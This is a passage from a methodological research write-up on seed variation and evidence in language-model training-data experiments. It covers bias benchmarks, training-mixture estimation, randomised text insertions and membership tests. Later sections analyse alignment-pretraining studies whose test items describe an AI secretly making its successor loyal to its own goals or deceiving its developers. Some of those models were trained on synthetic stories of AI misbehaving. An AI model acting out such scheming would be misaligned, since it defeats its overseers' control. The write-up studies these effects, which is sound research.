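Before rounding, the CrowS-Pairs score rises at every step. If the five models differed only by chance, this would happen one time in 120, and a steady rise or fall on either benchmark would happen one time in 30. A straight line fitted to the scores rises by 2.8 points over the series, with a standard error of 1.5 if σ is 1.21, so the trend is suggestive but not established. The StereoSet scores show no clear trend.

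With one run at each step, fitting a line is only slightly more precise than comparing the two ends of the series, where the standard error is 1.7. The intermediate recipes are more useful for showing whether the response is gradual. Using all three seeds would give 15 runs and reduce the standard error of the CrowS-Pairs trend to about 0.9.

The additional runs also improve the estimate of σ. If a detector's σ is about 2 points, a trend across the 15 runs would pass the 5 per cent threshold at a total change of 3.2 points. Comparing only the three runs at each end would require a change of 4.5 points.

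A real effect may not follow a straight line. For example, a model might acquire a skill once a source makes up a quarter of its training text and gain nothing from a larger share. The researcher should therefore state the expected direction of the effect beforehand and plot all the runs, not only the fitted line.

The series can't separate the effect of adding DCLM from the effect of removing Dolma, but the removals can sometimes help. If a detector's score falls as DCLM replaces Dolma, one explanation is that the models trained on less code. If so, the score should also fall when the developers remove code from Dolma and leave the other sources in place.

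DataDecide contains other ordered comparisons, and one of them, which uses FineWeb-Edu's classifier to select educational web pages from DCLM, shows a larger difference in bias. The original DCLM model scored 59.2 on CrowS-Pairs, compared with 55.4 for the model trained on the classifier's top 10 per cent of pages and 52.0 for the top 3 per cent. StereoSet scores fell in the same order, from 61.9 to 60.3 and then 60.0. The total drop on CrowS-Pairs is more than four times the typical difference between two Pythia seeds.

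The training data may well have caused this pattern, though it stands out partly because there were many recipes to compare. Testing the two unused seeds of each recipe could confirm the pattern. Even then, the filter may have lowered the scores by removing informal text like the test sentences, without much effect on the model's stereotypes.

### Holding out related recipes

The 25 recipes draw on overlapping sources, so they are not independent examples. The Dolma recipes share most of their text, and each mixture contains text from two other recipes. C4 and Falcon are also sources in Dolma 1.7, and most of the web corpora are different selections from Common Crawl.

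This matters when a researcher trains a detector on some recipes and tests it on others. Suppose the detector should recognise whether a model's training text included a large collection of code. A random split might put the model trained without Reddit in the training set and the model trained without Flan in the test set. These two models were trained on nearly the same text, so the detector could succeed by recognising Dolma rather than code.

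Holding out a whole family at a time is better. To hold out Dolma, for instance, the researcher should also exclude the DCLM mixtures from the training set, along with every seed and size of the held-out recipes. The two recipes without code are then a demanding test. They resemble Dolma in most other ways, but the detector should place them with the web corpora, which have no separate code collection.

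A similar problem arises when generalising about an intervention. Yahia and colleagues used the same quality classifier to keep the top 10 per cent of documents in two corpora. The CrowS-Pairs score rose by 3.7 points for Falcon with Common Crawl and fell by 1.9 points for DCLM. Each recipe had only one run, so seeds could explain part of this disagreement. But if it recurs, the filter's effect on bias depends on the corpus, and running more seeds on just one corpus would not have shown this. A claim about filtering in general needs several unrelated corpora, and DataDecide has only a few.

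### Detectors that estimate the data mixture

Some detectors try to estimate how much of a model's training text came from each source. Chen and colleagues call this problem inverse data mixing and list it as a direction for future research. Researchers can check these estimates directly against a documented mixture, as they can with the results of membership tests.

*LLMSurgeon*, by Luo, Cui and colleagues (2026), estimates the mixture from text that the model generates. It works in three steps:

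1. Train a classifier to recognise the source of a text, and measure how often it mistakes one source for another.
2. Generate text from the model with neutral prompts, and average the classifier's predictions.
3. Find the proportions that would produce this average, given the classifier's known mistakes.

For example, suppose the classifier labels 90 per cent of code as code, but also labels 20 per cent of web text as code. If it labels 34 per cent of the generated text as code, the true share of code, p, satisfies 0.9p + 0.2(1 − p) = 0.34, so p is 20 per cent. With more sources, there is a set of equations, which the method solves approximately while keeping every share at or above zero.

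This works only if the model generates each kind of text about as often as it appeared in training. The choice of prompts can change these proportions. For OLMo-1B, accuracy was 94 per cent with neutral prompts but only 23 per cent with prompts that asked for explanations.

Luo and colleagues measure accuracy by the overlap between the estimated and documented mixtures. They take the smaller of the two shares for each source and add these up. With six broad sources, the overlap was 79 to 95 per cent for four models. It was 63 to 66 per cent for two Pythia models with 17 sources, and 30 per cent for a coding model with 87 programming languages.

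High overlap is easy to achieve when most of the training text comes from the web. Luo and colleagues fixed their method on earlier OLMo models and then applied it to OLMo-3, where it reached 86.4 per cent:

| Source | OLMo-1B, documented | OLMo-3, documented | OLMo-3, estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web | 81.1% | 76.9% | 75.4% |
| GitHub | 13.4% | 7.1% | 12.4% |
| Wikipedia | 0.1% | 0.0% | 8.3% |
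| Books | 0.2% | 12.6% | 3.4% |
| ArXiv | 2.3% | 0.8% | 0.1% |
| StackExchange | 2.9% | 2.6% | 0.4% |

A guess that OLMo-3's mixture was the same as OLMo-1B's, made without looking at OLMo-3, would have reached 87.6 per cent. The method correctly found that most of the text came from the web, but it missed most of the increase in books. A better test would compare the method's estimates with such a guess and check whether they follow changes in the mixture.

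Luo and colleagues also trained GPT-2 models on mixtures they chose themselves. Overlap was 88 per cent for a mixture dominated by web text, 76 per cent for a balanced one and 50 per cent for one dominated by books. In another experiment, they replaced 5, 10 or 20 per cent of the training tokens with toxic text. The estimates rose with the amount of toxic text, but at 7.9, 12.0 and 22.7 per cent, each was 2 to 3 points too high. They did not include a model trained without toxic text, which might also have received an estimate of 2 or 3 per cent. They report only one model for each mixture, so the variation between seeds is unknown.

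Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) developed *WARP*, which estimates the data mixture used for fine-tuning from a model's weights. It needs the original model, the fine-tuned model and sample texts from each candidate source. It blends the two models' weights in different proportions to create 15 intermediate models. For each one, it calculates how training on a sample text would change the weights, and measures how strongly that change points towards the fine-tuned model. Sources whose texts produce the strongest changes in that direction probably made up a larger share of the mixture. A small neural network, trained on models with known mixtures, then converts these measurements into proportions.

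Huang and colleagues tested this with BERT and GPT-2 on four datasets, including news articles sorted by topic and reviews sorted by rating, and treated each category as a source. They fine-tuned each model on 40 mixtures per dataset, then trained the small network on 32 of the mixtures at a time and tested it on the other eight. The estimated shares were off by an average of 4.6 percentage points for BERT and 10.4 for GPT-2. A method based on membership tests was off by an average of 6.3 points for BERT and 14.1 for GPT-2, and guessing equal shares would be off by an average of 15.4.

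They don't report repeating any mixture with a new seed. Still, every mixture involved a separate fine-tuning run, so the average error includes some variation between runs. The design can't show how much of the error would remain after averaging over seeds. All the fine-tuned models of one type also started from the same pretrained weights. A full pretraining run changes weights far more than fine-tuning does, so it is uncertain whether blending them would work there.

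Researchers could use DataDecide to run the seed test that LLMSurgeon still lacks. The method probably can't distinguish the web corpora from one another, because when Luo and colleagues treated C4 and Common Crawl as separate sources, overlap for OLMo-1B fell from 94 to 20 per cent. Code is a more promising target, since its estimated share should be substantial for the full Dolma models, close to zero for the models trained without code, and steadily lower as DCLM replaces Dolma. With three 1B runs of each recipe, researchers could check whether these differences are larger than the variation between seeds.

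## Randomised insertions within one training run

For detectors that report on individual texts, random insertions can replace repeated training runs, which saves a lot of compute. In Hubble, training one 8B model on 100 billion tokens took about 7,600 GPU-hours. Training ten seeds in each of two arms would have taken about 152,000 GPU-hours, roughly three-quarters of the 200,000 or so that Wei and colleagues used for the entire project.

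In *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026) explain that this approach assumes the inserted and withheld texts differ only by chance, and that inserting one text leaves the model's behaviour on the others unchanged. Random assignment ensures the first but not the second, because every text changes the same weights. They note that researchers have paid this problem little attention. The approach also gives only an average effect over many texts, not the effect on any one.

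### How Hubble's texts enter the training data

Hubble's eight main models cover every combination of two sizes (1 and 8 billion parameters), two amounts of training text (100 and 500 billion tokens), and training with or without insertions. Wei and colleagues call the models with insertions "perturbed" and the others "standard". The inserted texts include passages from books and Wikipedia, biographies, chat logs and benchmark questions with their answers.

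The researchers randomly assigned each text to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, with fewer levels for small collections. For every text with 256 copies, there were about ten with one copy and 28 with none. They also removed 7,540 documents from the corpus that matched texts on the list, because these would have made the copy counts wrong.

A training sequence in Hubble has 2,048 tokens and usually holds several documents, separated by end-of-document tokens. To insert a text, the software picks a sequence, places the text in a gap between two documents, and trims the sequence back to 2,048 tokens without cutting the inserted text. No sequence receives more than one insertion.

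The copies total 79.9 million tokens spread over 818,000 sequences, an average of about 98 tokens each. That is 0.08 per cent of the tokens in the smaller corpus and 0.016 per cent in the larger one. Even in the smaller corpus, more than 98 per cent of sequences contain no insertion, and the order of the training data stays almost the same.

The models' weights may still differ considerably. In a 100-billion-token run, an average batch of 1,024 sequences contains 17 insertions, so the standard and perturbed models start to diverge almost immediately, when training is most sensitive to small changes. On six benchmarks, the accuracy of the 1B models differed by at most 2 points. But on WSC, which tests whether a model can tell what a pronoun refers to, the perturbed model scored 5 points lower than the standard one after 100 billion tokens and 4 points higher after 500 billion. Because these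 differences go in opposite directions, they look more like variation between runs than an effect of the insertions.

### Copies, dilution and forgetting

How many copies a model needs to memorise a text depends on how memorisation is measured. In the models trained on 100 billion tokens, a single copy raised accuracy on questions from three benchmarks. The 8B model gave Wikipedia passages a noticeably higher probability after four copies, but began to reproduce them word for word only after 16. After 16 copies of a biography, it could also fill in a missing personal detail almost every time if the prompt included the rest of the text.

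In the 8B models, memorisation rose more slowly with the number of copies when the corpus was larger. Wei and colleagues call this dilution and recommend it as a way to protect sensitive text. Randomising the texts doesn't help to establish this result, because the result comes from comparing two training runs. In the longer run, the inserted text is a smaller share of the corpus, but the copies are also further apart. With 256 copies, the average gap grows from about 190 training steps to about 930, which gives the model more time to forget each one.

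Six further 1B models show that a model can forget texts it saw early in training. Wei and colleagues inserted the texts during only one half or one quarter of each model's training. When all the copies came in the first quarter, the final model showed no memorisation of them. When they all came in the last quarter, the final model memorised more than the model that received them throughout training.

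This seems to contradict Biderman and colleagues, who found that a text's position in training had little effect on memorisation in Pythia. But Pythia's data was shuffled, so a text with many copies would usually have some near the end of training. Hubble's timing models received no copies after a certain point.

A text that appears only once may behave differently again. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) reran the last stage of OLMo 2 1B's pretraining, which covers 50 billion tokens. They formed 7,814 pairs of documents with similar sources, lengths and difficulty, and flipped a coin to decide which document in each pair to insert. The developers had already released a run with the same seed and data order but without the insertions, so the researchers needed to train only one new model.

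Banaei and colleagues measured how much an insertion raised a document's log-likelihood, which is the logarithm of the probability the model gives to each token, averaged over the document and expressed in nats. Early insertions raised it by 0.084 nats at first, but only 21 per cent of that rise remained at the end of training. Late insertions raised it by only 0.022 nats, because the learning rate had fallen, but 82 per cent of that rise remained. In both cases about 0.018 nats was left, so a researcher who looked only at the final model could conclude that nothing had been forgotten. Banaei and colleagues caution that this balance depends on the learning-rate schedule.

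### Membership tests at each number of copies

In many evaluations of membership tests, the texts in the training data differ in age or topic from those left out, so a test can score well by detecting that difference rather than membership. Hubble avoids this problem by randomly assigning texts to be included or left out.

The table shows results for the simplest test, which scores each text by the probability the model assigns to it. Each figure is an AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen inserted text scores higher than a randomly chosen withheld one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. All three models trained on 500 billion tokens.

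| Model and type of text | 1 copy | 4 copies | 16 copies | 64 copies | 256 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B perturbed, book passages | 0.539 | 0.556 | 0.732 | 0.996 | 1.0 |
| 8B perturbed, biographies | 0.538 | 0.652 | 0.897 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 1B perturbed, book passages | 0.520 | 0.504 | 0.552 | 0.730 | 0.999 |
| 1B perturbed, biographies | 0.506 | 0.557 | 0.696 | 0.928 | 1.0 |
| 8B standard, book passages | 0.522 | 0.486 | 0.495 | 0.540 | 0.545 |
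| 8B standard, biographies | 0.489 | 0.499 | 0.519 | 0.486 | 0.516 |

The test identifies texts with 256 copies almost perfectly but barely works on those with one. The standard model had none of these texts in its training data, so its scores show how far an AUC can differ from 0.5 by chance. In a collection with 2,800 withheld texts, the standard deviation of this variation is about 0.03 for a group of 100 texts with 256 copies and about 0.01 for a group of 1,000 texts with one copy.

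By that measure, the perturbed 8B model's score of 0.539 for passages with one copy looks clearly better than guessing, but more than half of the margin has nothing to do with training on them. The standard model scored 0.522 on the same passages, so they happened to be slightly easier to predict than the withheld ones. Randomisation makes such imbalances small on average, and comparison with the standard model helps to correct those that remain.

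The best test also depends on the number of copies. For passages with 16 copies in the 8B model's training data, MinK%++, which focuses on a text's least expected tokens, scored 0.813 and the simple test scored 0.732. With 256 copies, the simple test had a perfect score and MinK%++ scored 0.949.

These scores may be somewhat better than a detector would achieve on ordinary documents, because ordinary documents are often split between two training sequences and Hubble's inserted texts never are.

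An average effect can be clear even when a detector can't reliably identify individual documents. Banaei and colleagues compared their model with the matching run without insertions, a much better reference than an outside investigator would have. The AUC for documents inserted once was 0.767, but at a threshold that flagged 1 per cent of withheld documents, the test flagged only 3.8 per cent of the inserted ones. But with 13 matched pairs, there was an 80 per cent chance of detecting that the inserted documents, taken together, had been in the training data.

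### Two ways to compare the models

Suppose researchers choose four of eight biographies at random to insert. The perturbed model gives the inserted biographies log-likelihoods of −2.1, −2.4, −2.6 and −2.9, and the withheld ones −2.8, −3.0, −3.1 and −3.5. The averages are −2.5 and −3.1, a gap of 0.6. There are 70 ways to choose four biographies out of eight, and only two of them, including the actual choice, give a gap at least this large. So the one-sided p-value from this single training run is 2/70, or about 0.03.

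The researchers could instead compare the perturbed model with the standard one. Adding invented averages for the standard model gives this table:

| | Inserted biographies | Withheld biographies | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbed model | −2.5 | −3.1 | 0.6 |
| Standard model | −3.3 | −3.4 | 0.1 |
| Perturbed minus standard | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

On the inserted biographies, the perturbed model is 0.8 higher than the other model, but it is also 0.3 higher on biographies that neither model trained on. It may have learned the general style of the biographies, or the two runs may differ by chance. Subtracting the 0.3 leaves 0.5 as the estimated effect of inserting a particular biography. This is slightly less than the 0.6 gap within the perturbed model because the inserted biographies were already a little easier.

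Wei and colleagues found that the perturbed models gave withheld biographies a higher probability than the standard models did. Banaei and colleagues measured a similar effect on arXiv papers. Papers they never inserted gained 0.042 nats, and inserting a paper added only another 0.023. Comparing the two models on the inserted papers alone would have given about 0.065 nats, almost three times the effect of the insertion.

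Seed variation is unlikely to explain the gain on withheld papers. The average difference between two official runs with different seeds was only 0.0001 nats on documents that were never inserted, with a standard deviation of 0.0075 across documents. arXiv papers made up 90 per cent of the inserted tokens, so the model had probably become better at predicting such papers in general.

In a membership test, this gain can easily look like evidence about particular documents. Banaei and colleagues compared sets of 13 arXiv papers, none of which they had inserted, with withheld posts from StackExchange, a question-and-answer site. The test wrongly identified the papers as training data more than 99.9 per cent of the time. Using more papers would not have helped, because the gain affected arXiv papers as a group.

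### Checking whether insertions interfere

Wei and colleagues trained three more 1B models on 100 billion tokens to test whether different kinds of insertion affected one another. One model received only the copyright-related texts, another only the privacy-related texts, and the third only the benchmark questions. Each memorised its inserted texts about as well as the model that received all three kinds. Because the models came from separate runs, this also suggests that average memorisation doesn't depend heavily on the particular run.

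This check can't rule out interference between texts of the same kind, which clearly occurred in Hubble. ELLie, a benchmark on sentences with omitted words, contains groups of questions that share their first sentence. Random assignment often gave questions in the same group different numbers of copies, so the perturbed models answered more than half of the withheld questions correctly, while the standard models answered almost none. Wei and colleagues concluded that they could not use ELLie to study dilution. Assigning the same number of copies to every question in a group would have avoided much of the problem.

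Interference can also lower scores. WinoGrande's questions come in pairs with nearly identical wording and opposite answers, and Wei and colleagues inserted only one question from each pair. The perturbed models did worse on the partners of inserted questions than on unrelated withheld questions.

Researchers can check for interference between experiments before they start a full run. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) resumed training from a checkpoint for a few steps with the data for one experiment, then measured the outcomes of all the others. They first tried this on benchmarks, which they expected to interfere with each other. Training on the answers to ARC Easy raised accuracy on ARC Challenge, a harder set of science questions, by 6.2 points.

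They found no such effects among the ten experiments they planned to combine, although the method didn't suit one of these, on verbatim memorisation. They then ran all ten while training a single model on 210 billion tokens, changing 1.8 per cent of the data. On 10,000 unrelated benchmark questions, the model scored 55.15 per cent, compared with 55.51 for the original. A gap of that size could easily arise from a change of random seed alone. Bordt and Pawelczyk advise more caution when experiments change a large share of the data or target similar behaviours.

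### What a single run leaves open

Within a run, the number of texts determines how precise the estimate is. Banaei and colleagues estimate the average effect of one insertion at 0.0221 nats, with a standard error of 0.0004, based on 4,832 pairs. That standard error covers variation between documents, but not between training runs. If the average effect varied between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.002, the uncertainty about the effect in a new run would be five times as large as the reported standard error.

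The estimate was still 0.0221 when they replaced the reference model with an official run that used another seed. But they trained only one model with the insertions, so they could not measure how much its response would vary between training runs.

*Learned, Then Lost* (2026) reverses the design, using few texts and many runs. It describes inserting a single passage at step 200 in runs with eight different seeds, and comparing each run with another that used the same seed. The effect was about 0.04 nats at step 249 but undetectable at the end of training. This is better evidence that the result recurs across seeds, though it covers very few passages.

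A study can contain both strong and weak comparisons. In *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining*, von Arx and Dieudonné (2026) divided book excerpts into 12 groups of 2,810, balanced by how predictable they were, and repeated them between 1 and 128 times in the training of two 3B models. One model was trained to predict text from left to right, and the other was trained partly to fill in missing passages. Memorisation rose with repetition, a finding based on thousands of excerpts in each model. The left-to-right model memorised more excerpts overall by the paper's strictest measure, with 3,279 successful extractions against 2,230. But the study trained each model only once, so some of this gap could be due to chance differences between the runs.

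The same limit applies to any trait of a whole model. If a probe suggested that Hubble's perturbed 8B model had a stronger tendency to reveal personal details than the standard one, researchers would have to train several models with the biographies and several without to find out whether the insertions were the cause.

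## Judging findings from variants trained only once

Most large variants were trained only once, so their σ, the standard deviation across training seeds, is unknown. A researcher can still calculate how large σ would have to be for seeds alone to explain the gap between two models. If it would have to be implausibly large, the claim that the gap would recur is credible even without reruns. If an ordinary σ would be enough, the gap is weak evidence about the recipes.

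The models in *Alignment Pretraining* suit this exercise because the gaps between the four main ones range from half a point to 42 points.

### Four arms and two sets of questions

Tice and colleagues pretrained each of their 6.9B models on about 500 billion tokens of web text. A second stage, called midtraining, added 50 billion tokens of longer and higher-quality text, including multiple-choice questions. The baseline was trained on ordinary text in both stages. For the filtered arm, they removed most of the text about AI. For the other two arms, they added synthetic documents, about 1 per cent of the total, in which AI systems behave badly (the misalignment arm) or well (the alignment arm).

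Each test question describes a situation and gives an AI two possible actions. In one question, the AI is designing its successor and can either give it the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own goals. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action. The synthetic documents cover the scenarios in the article questions, but not those in the textbook questions.

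| Arm | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 45% | 40% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% |
| Misalignment | 51% | 40% |
| Alignment | 9% | 6% |

A model with no preference would score 50 per cent. The misalignment arm's 51 per cent is close to that, and the baseline's 45 per cent does not show a strong tendency to misbehave. The baseline also had the strongest bias towards whichever answer came first, and averaging over both answer orders pulls such a model's score towards 50 per cent.

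The published error bars are standard errors of up to 2 points across eight prompt formats (four wordings, each with the answers in both orders). They measure how much one finished model's score depends on how the question is presented. The 6-point gap between the baseline and the misalignment arm is about 2.7 times its standard error, which is fair support for the claim that these two models differ. The error bars don't indicate whether the gap would recur if the models were trained again, because all eight formats test the same training run of each model.

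Tice and colleagues trained each arm only once because of cost. They put each run at about $35,000, so four more seeds for each of the four arms would have added about $560,000. They write that training dynamics are "surprisingly stable across seeds", citing PolyPythias among other work. They also say they account for variance by using several prompt formats and reporting checkpoints from midtraining, but checkpoints from one run all share its seed.

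### How much seed noise a gap can withstand

The gap between two runs of the same recipe has a standard deviation of √2 × σ, and it exceeds 1.96 times that amount in 5 per cent of pairs. Setting this threshold equal to the observed gap gives the break-even σ:

break-even σ = |gap| / (1.96 × √2) ≈ |gap| / 2.77.

If the true σ is smaller than this, seeds alone would produce such a large gap less than 5 per cent of the time.

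| Comparison | Gap, article questions | Break-even σ | Gap, textbook questions | Break-even σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment and baseline | 35.5 points | 12.8 | 33.7 points | 12.2 |
| Filtered and baseline | 13.8 | 5.0 | 17.9 | 6.5 |
| Misalignment and baseline | 6.1 | 2.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Alignment and misalignment | 41.6 | 15.0 | 34.2 | 12.3 |

With a σ of 12.8 points, reruns of the baseline would score anywhere from about 20 to 70 per cent on the article questions. With a σ of 2.2, they would mostly score between 40 and 49 per cent. The narrower range would be unsurprising for a test with 2,671 questions, but the wider one would be extraordinary.

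The formula assumes that the seeds are independent, that scores follow a bell curve, that σ is the same in both arms, and that the researcher planned only one comparison. The last two assumptions fail here. A model that chooses the misaligned action 9 per cent of the time has little room to score lower, so its σ is probably smaller than the baseline's. If that smaller σ were close to zero, the baseline's σ would have to be about 18 points to explain the gap, which makes it even less likely that the alignment result is due to variation between seeds.

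Comparing three arms with one baseline has the opposite effect. With a Bonferroni correction, the break-even values for the article questions fall to 10.5 points for the alignment arm, 4.1 for the filtered arm and 1.8 for the misalignment arm. A baseline run that happened to score high would also make both the filtered and alignment arms look better. Comparing the alignment and misalignment arms directly avoids this problem because it doesn't use the baseline, and the gap between them is the largest.

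### Which published σ is a fair comparison

The most reassuring figures are for accuracy on ordinary benchmarks. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* reports standard deviations across three seeds of 0.15 to 1.4 points on individual tasks for one of its 1.34B recipes, and 0.3 points for the overall average. Chance has more scope to affect answers to the alignment questions, because almost any training text helps a model learn common facts and ordinary language, while far less of it bears on whether an AI would deceive its developers. If those answers varied as little as benchmark accuracy, even the 6-point gap would be convincing.

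Stereotype tests are closer to the alignment test, since they also measure a preference between two options. Across the ten Pythia seeds, σ was 1.2 points for CrowS-Pairs overall and 5.9 for its 72 questions on physical appearance. The alignment test is longer than all of CrowS-Pairs, which should reduce its σ. But the Pythia models were much smaller, and CrowS-Pairs compares the probabilities of whole sentences, so the model doesn't have to handle a multiple-choice format. Seeds can differ in whether a model learns that format at all.

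On PIQA, a test of physical common sense with two options per question, the baseline scored 66 per cent and the alignment arm 55 per cent after further training as chat assistants. Tice and colleagues suggest that reshuffled data may have contributed to such losses. They also trained a model from scratch on filtered text mixed with the same alignment documents. This was the only other full run to use those documents, and it scored 66 per cent, so the 11-point loss did not recur.

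Across all eleven of the suite's models that had this further training, PIQA scores have a standard deviation of 4.9 points, although none of the changes concerned physical common sense. This isn't a true measure of variation between repeated runs (σ), because the models differ in recipe and some share most of their training. If we used it as a rough estimate of σ, the alignment result would remain secure, the filtering result would be borderline, and the misalignment arm's 6-point gap would be unremarkable.

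### What else differs between the arms

| Arm | Intended change | Other differences from the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered | A blocklist removed 9.3% of pretraining documents and 7.9% of midtraining documents | The researchers resampled the remaining text to fill the space, so 46.5 billion of the 500 billion pretraining tokens are repeats |
| Misalignment | 5.5 billion tokens about AI systems behaving badly | About 1% more training, in a different order; language models wrote the added text |
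| Alignment | 5.5 billion tokens about AI systems behaving well | The same as for the misalignment arm |

The blocklist was deliberately broad. It removed any document that mentioned a large language model, and any that combined a word such as "robot" with a word such as "dangerous". The researchers found that it also removed articles on science, software, biology and the military. Training with more seeds would not show whether the filtered arm scored lower because it lost stories about bad AI or because it lost some of this other text.

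The baseline also has a different history, because its pretraining run comes from *Deep Ignorance* and Tice and colleagues added only the midtraining. The best comparison for attribution is again between the alignment and misalignment arms, which had similar amounts of synthetic text in similar formats. They differ mainly in how the AI systems in their documents behave.

### Adding the documents late in training

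Tice and colleagues also made branches, some of which received the synthetic documents only in midtraining. Others received them only at the end, in an extra billion tokens of training, half of which were synthetic. The table gives the share of misaligned choices on the article questions.

| Documents added | No synthetic documents | Throughout training | Midtraining only | Extra training at the end |
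|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment, with unfiltered text | 44.7% | 9.2% | 6.0% | 0.9% |
| Alignment, with filtered text | 30.9% | 4.2% | 2.3% | 2.8% |
| Misalignment, with unfiltered text | 44.7% | 50.8% | 67.2% | 73.5% |

The alignment documents lowered the score in every case, with both unfiltered and filtered text. This is the closest the suite comes to a replication. Five of the models were trained separately from the start, and the two with alignment documents have the lowest scores. That would happen by chance one time in ten, which is the lowest probability a permutation test can give with so few models. The gaps between the scores are large enough to make the evidence much stronger than that probability alone.

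The late branches also provide better evidence about the misalignment documents than the researchers' main result of 51 per cent. The two models with extra training at the end started from the same parent and trained for the same number of tokens, but one chose the misaligned action 0.9 per cent of the time and the other 73.5 per cent. Even if the two runs were unrelated, the break-even σ would be 26 points, and their shared history should make chance differences smaller. The gap on the textbook questions is almost as large, 0.6 against 67.9 per cent.

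So misalignment documents can clearly make a model choose worse actions when it is trained on them last. It is still uncertain whether they do so when spread throughout training. The midtraining branches may also share less with their parent than late Pythia branches share with theirs, because midtraining raised the learning rate back to three-quarters of its peak.

### Held-out questions and further training

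The textbook questions test whether the alignment model merely learned the answers to particular scenarios. Its score fell by 34 points on them, almost as much as on the article questions, so it learned something broader. But Claude Opus 4.5 wrote both sets in the same format, and the model may have learned to recognise the kind of answer that Claude presents as aligned. Held-out questions also can't replace training with several seeds, because a single run that happened to develop a preference for cautious-sounding answers would do well on both sets.

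A personality test depends less on the training documents. The alignment model scored lower than the baseline on Machiavellianism and psychopathy, which is evidence of a broader effect. The filtered model scored higher than the baseline on the negative traits. Tice and colleagues suggest that it had learned little about how an AI system should behave and that its answers were closer to chance. That explanation doesn't fit the results on their own questions, where the filtered model's answers were further from chance than the baseline's.

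The researchers next gave all four models the same post-training, which turns a model that continues text into a chat assistant. It consisted of training on example conversations and then on pairs of better and worse replies. The results on the article questions include a reversal:

| Arm | Before post-training | After, no system prompt | After, told to be helpful, honest and harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
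| Baseline | 44.7% | 34.9% | 33.5% |
| Filtered | 30.9% | 30.8% | 27.7% |
| Misalignment | 50.8% | 26.9% | 20.9% |
| Alignment | 9.2% | 13.2% | 9.3% |

The alignment model remained the best after several billion tokens of further training, though its lead over the baseline without a system prompt shrank from 36 points to 22. Seeds could still be responsible for the difference, since a chance difference between two pretraining runs could also survive that training.

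The misalignment model had the worst score before post-training but scored better than both the baseline and the filtered model afterward. It beat the baseline by 8.0 points without a system prompt and by 12.6 with one. The break-even values for these gaps are 2.9 and 4.5, both higher than the 2.2 for the original 6-point gap in the other direction. If the original gap is enough to conclude that the documents made the model worse, the later gaps are enough to conclude that the same documents made it better after post-training.

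Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for post-training to target. The timing of exposure would then matter, because the models that read the misalignment documents only late in training still scored 45 or 46 per cent after post-training, worse than the baseline. The result may also come from an unusual training run. The misalignment model's score had already dropped sharply in the first 2,000 steps of midtraining, although the share of misalignment documents had not changed. The researchers found no obvious error in their set-up. Training this one variant again with a different seed would be especially informative.

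### The Deep Ignorance models

O'Brien and colleagues trained models on different amounts of technical text about hazardous biology. They flagged documents with a keyword blocklist and, in some arms, used a classifier to clear those flagged by mistake. The strongest filter removed every flagged document, which was 8.4 per cent of documents in pretraining and 9.4 per cent in the second stage. Another main arm used the same filter in pretraining but added the classifier in the second stage, which lowered the share removed there to 5.0 per cent. The researchers replaced the removed documents with other text, so the filtered models trained for slightly more than one pass over their data.

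The model card for EleutherAI's *deep-ignorance-unfiltered* lists 18 models, none of which repeats another with a new seed. O'Brien and colleagues did try four times per model to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning, but those repeats don't measure how much results would vary if pretraining were repeated.

Filtering clearly reduced the targeted knowledge. On the version of the test where the model can't compare the answers, the baseline scored 36.3 per cent and the most strictly filtered model scored 24.4, about the same as guessing. The break-even σ is 4.3 points if both arms have the same σ. But a model that guesses on 1,076 four-option questions has a σ of only about 1.3 points, so the baseline's σ would have to be about 6 points to explain the gap.

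That seems unlikely. Four other filtered models scored between 25.2 and 29.4 per cent, and the one with the weakest filter scored highest of the four. These models aren't fully independent, since several appear to share a pretraining run. On MMLU, the broad test of knowledge, the baseline and the five filtered models all scored within 1.8 points of one another, which suggests that scores for factual knowledge don't vary much between these runs. The mechanism is also simple, because a model has little chance to learn specialised facts from documents left out of its training data.

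Some differences between these models are better supported than others. On LAMBADA, the six scores range from 46.9 to 54.1 per cent, with no relation to the strength of the filter. A researcher who compared only the baseline and one filtered model could easily mistake this variation for a side effect of filtering. O'Brien and colleagues warn that removing so much text may affect behaviour in ways that standard benchmarks miss.

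### Attempts to repeat the results

In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported a partial replication of the alignment result. The researchers took a pretrained model the size of o4-mini, one of OpenAI's reasoning models, and made three versions. They trained one on 230,000 of the alignment documents, one on the same number of misalignment documents, and one on neither. They then trained all three to reason through mathematics, coding and similar problems, but gave them no safety training.

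On the original questions, the three models ranked in the expected order, which would happen by chance one time in six. The gaps were smaller, and scores were much better overall. The agreement is more persuasive alongside the first study's large gaps, and it comes from a different model and training process. It is evidence only for the effect of documents added late in training, because OpenAI did not repeat pretraining.

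The effect did not extend reliably to other behaviour. In chat-based tests, models trained on either kind of document scored at least as well as the baseline, and the misalignment documents gave the better result on one benchmark. When the models acted as agents, the three models' average scores did not differ significantly. OpenAI suggests that training on either kind of document may make AI misbehaviour more salient and help later training. This resembles the reversal that Tice and colleagues found after post-training. However, OpenAI's documents came late, and in the original suite the late misalignment branches stayed worse than the baseline. Both projects had only one run per arm, so the reversal remains a hypothesis.

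The closest later work on filtering, *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026), covers a different subject, medicine. It removed medical text from the training data of models, the largest of which had at least a billion parameters, and also trained some of them to predict such text badly. At 1B parameters, the models given this extra training needed over 20 times as much medical text to catch up with an unfiltered model as those that were only filtered. The study extends the idea that changes during pretraining are hard to undo, but it doesn't rerun any *Deep Ignorance* arm.

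No one appears to have published tests of probes or model diffing on either suite. *Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026) uses a *Deep Ignorance* model, but it studies whether safety learned in pretraining can transfer to other models.

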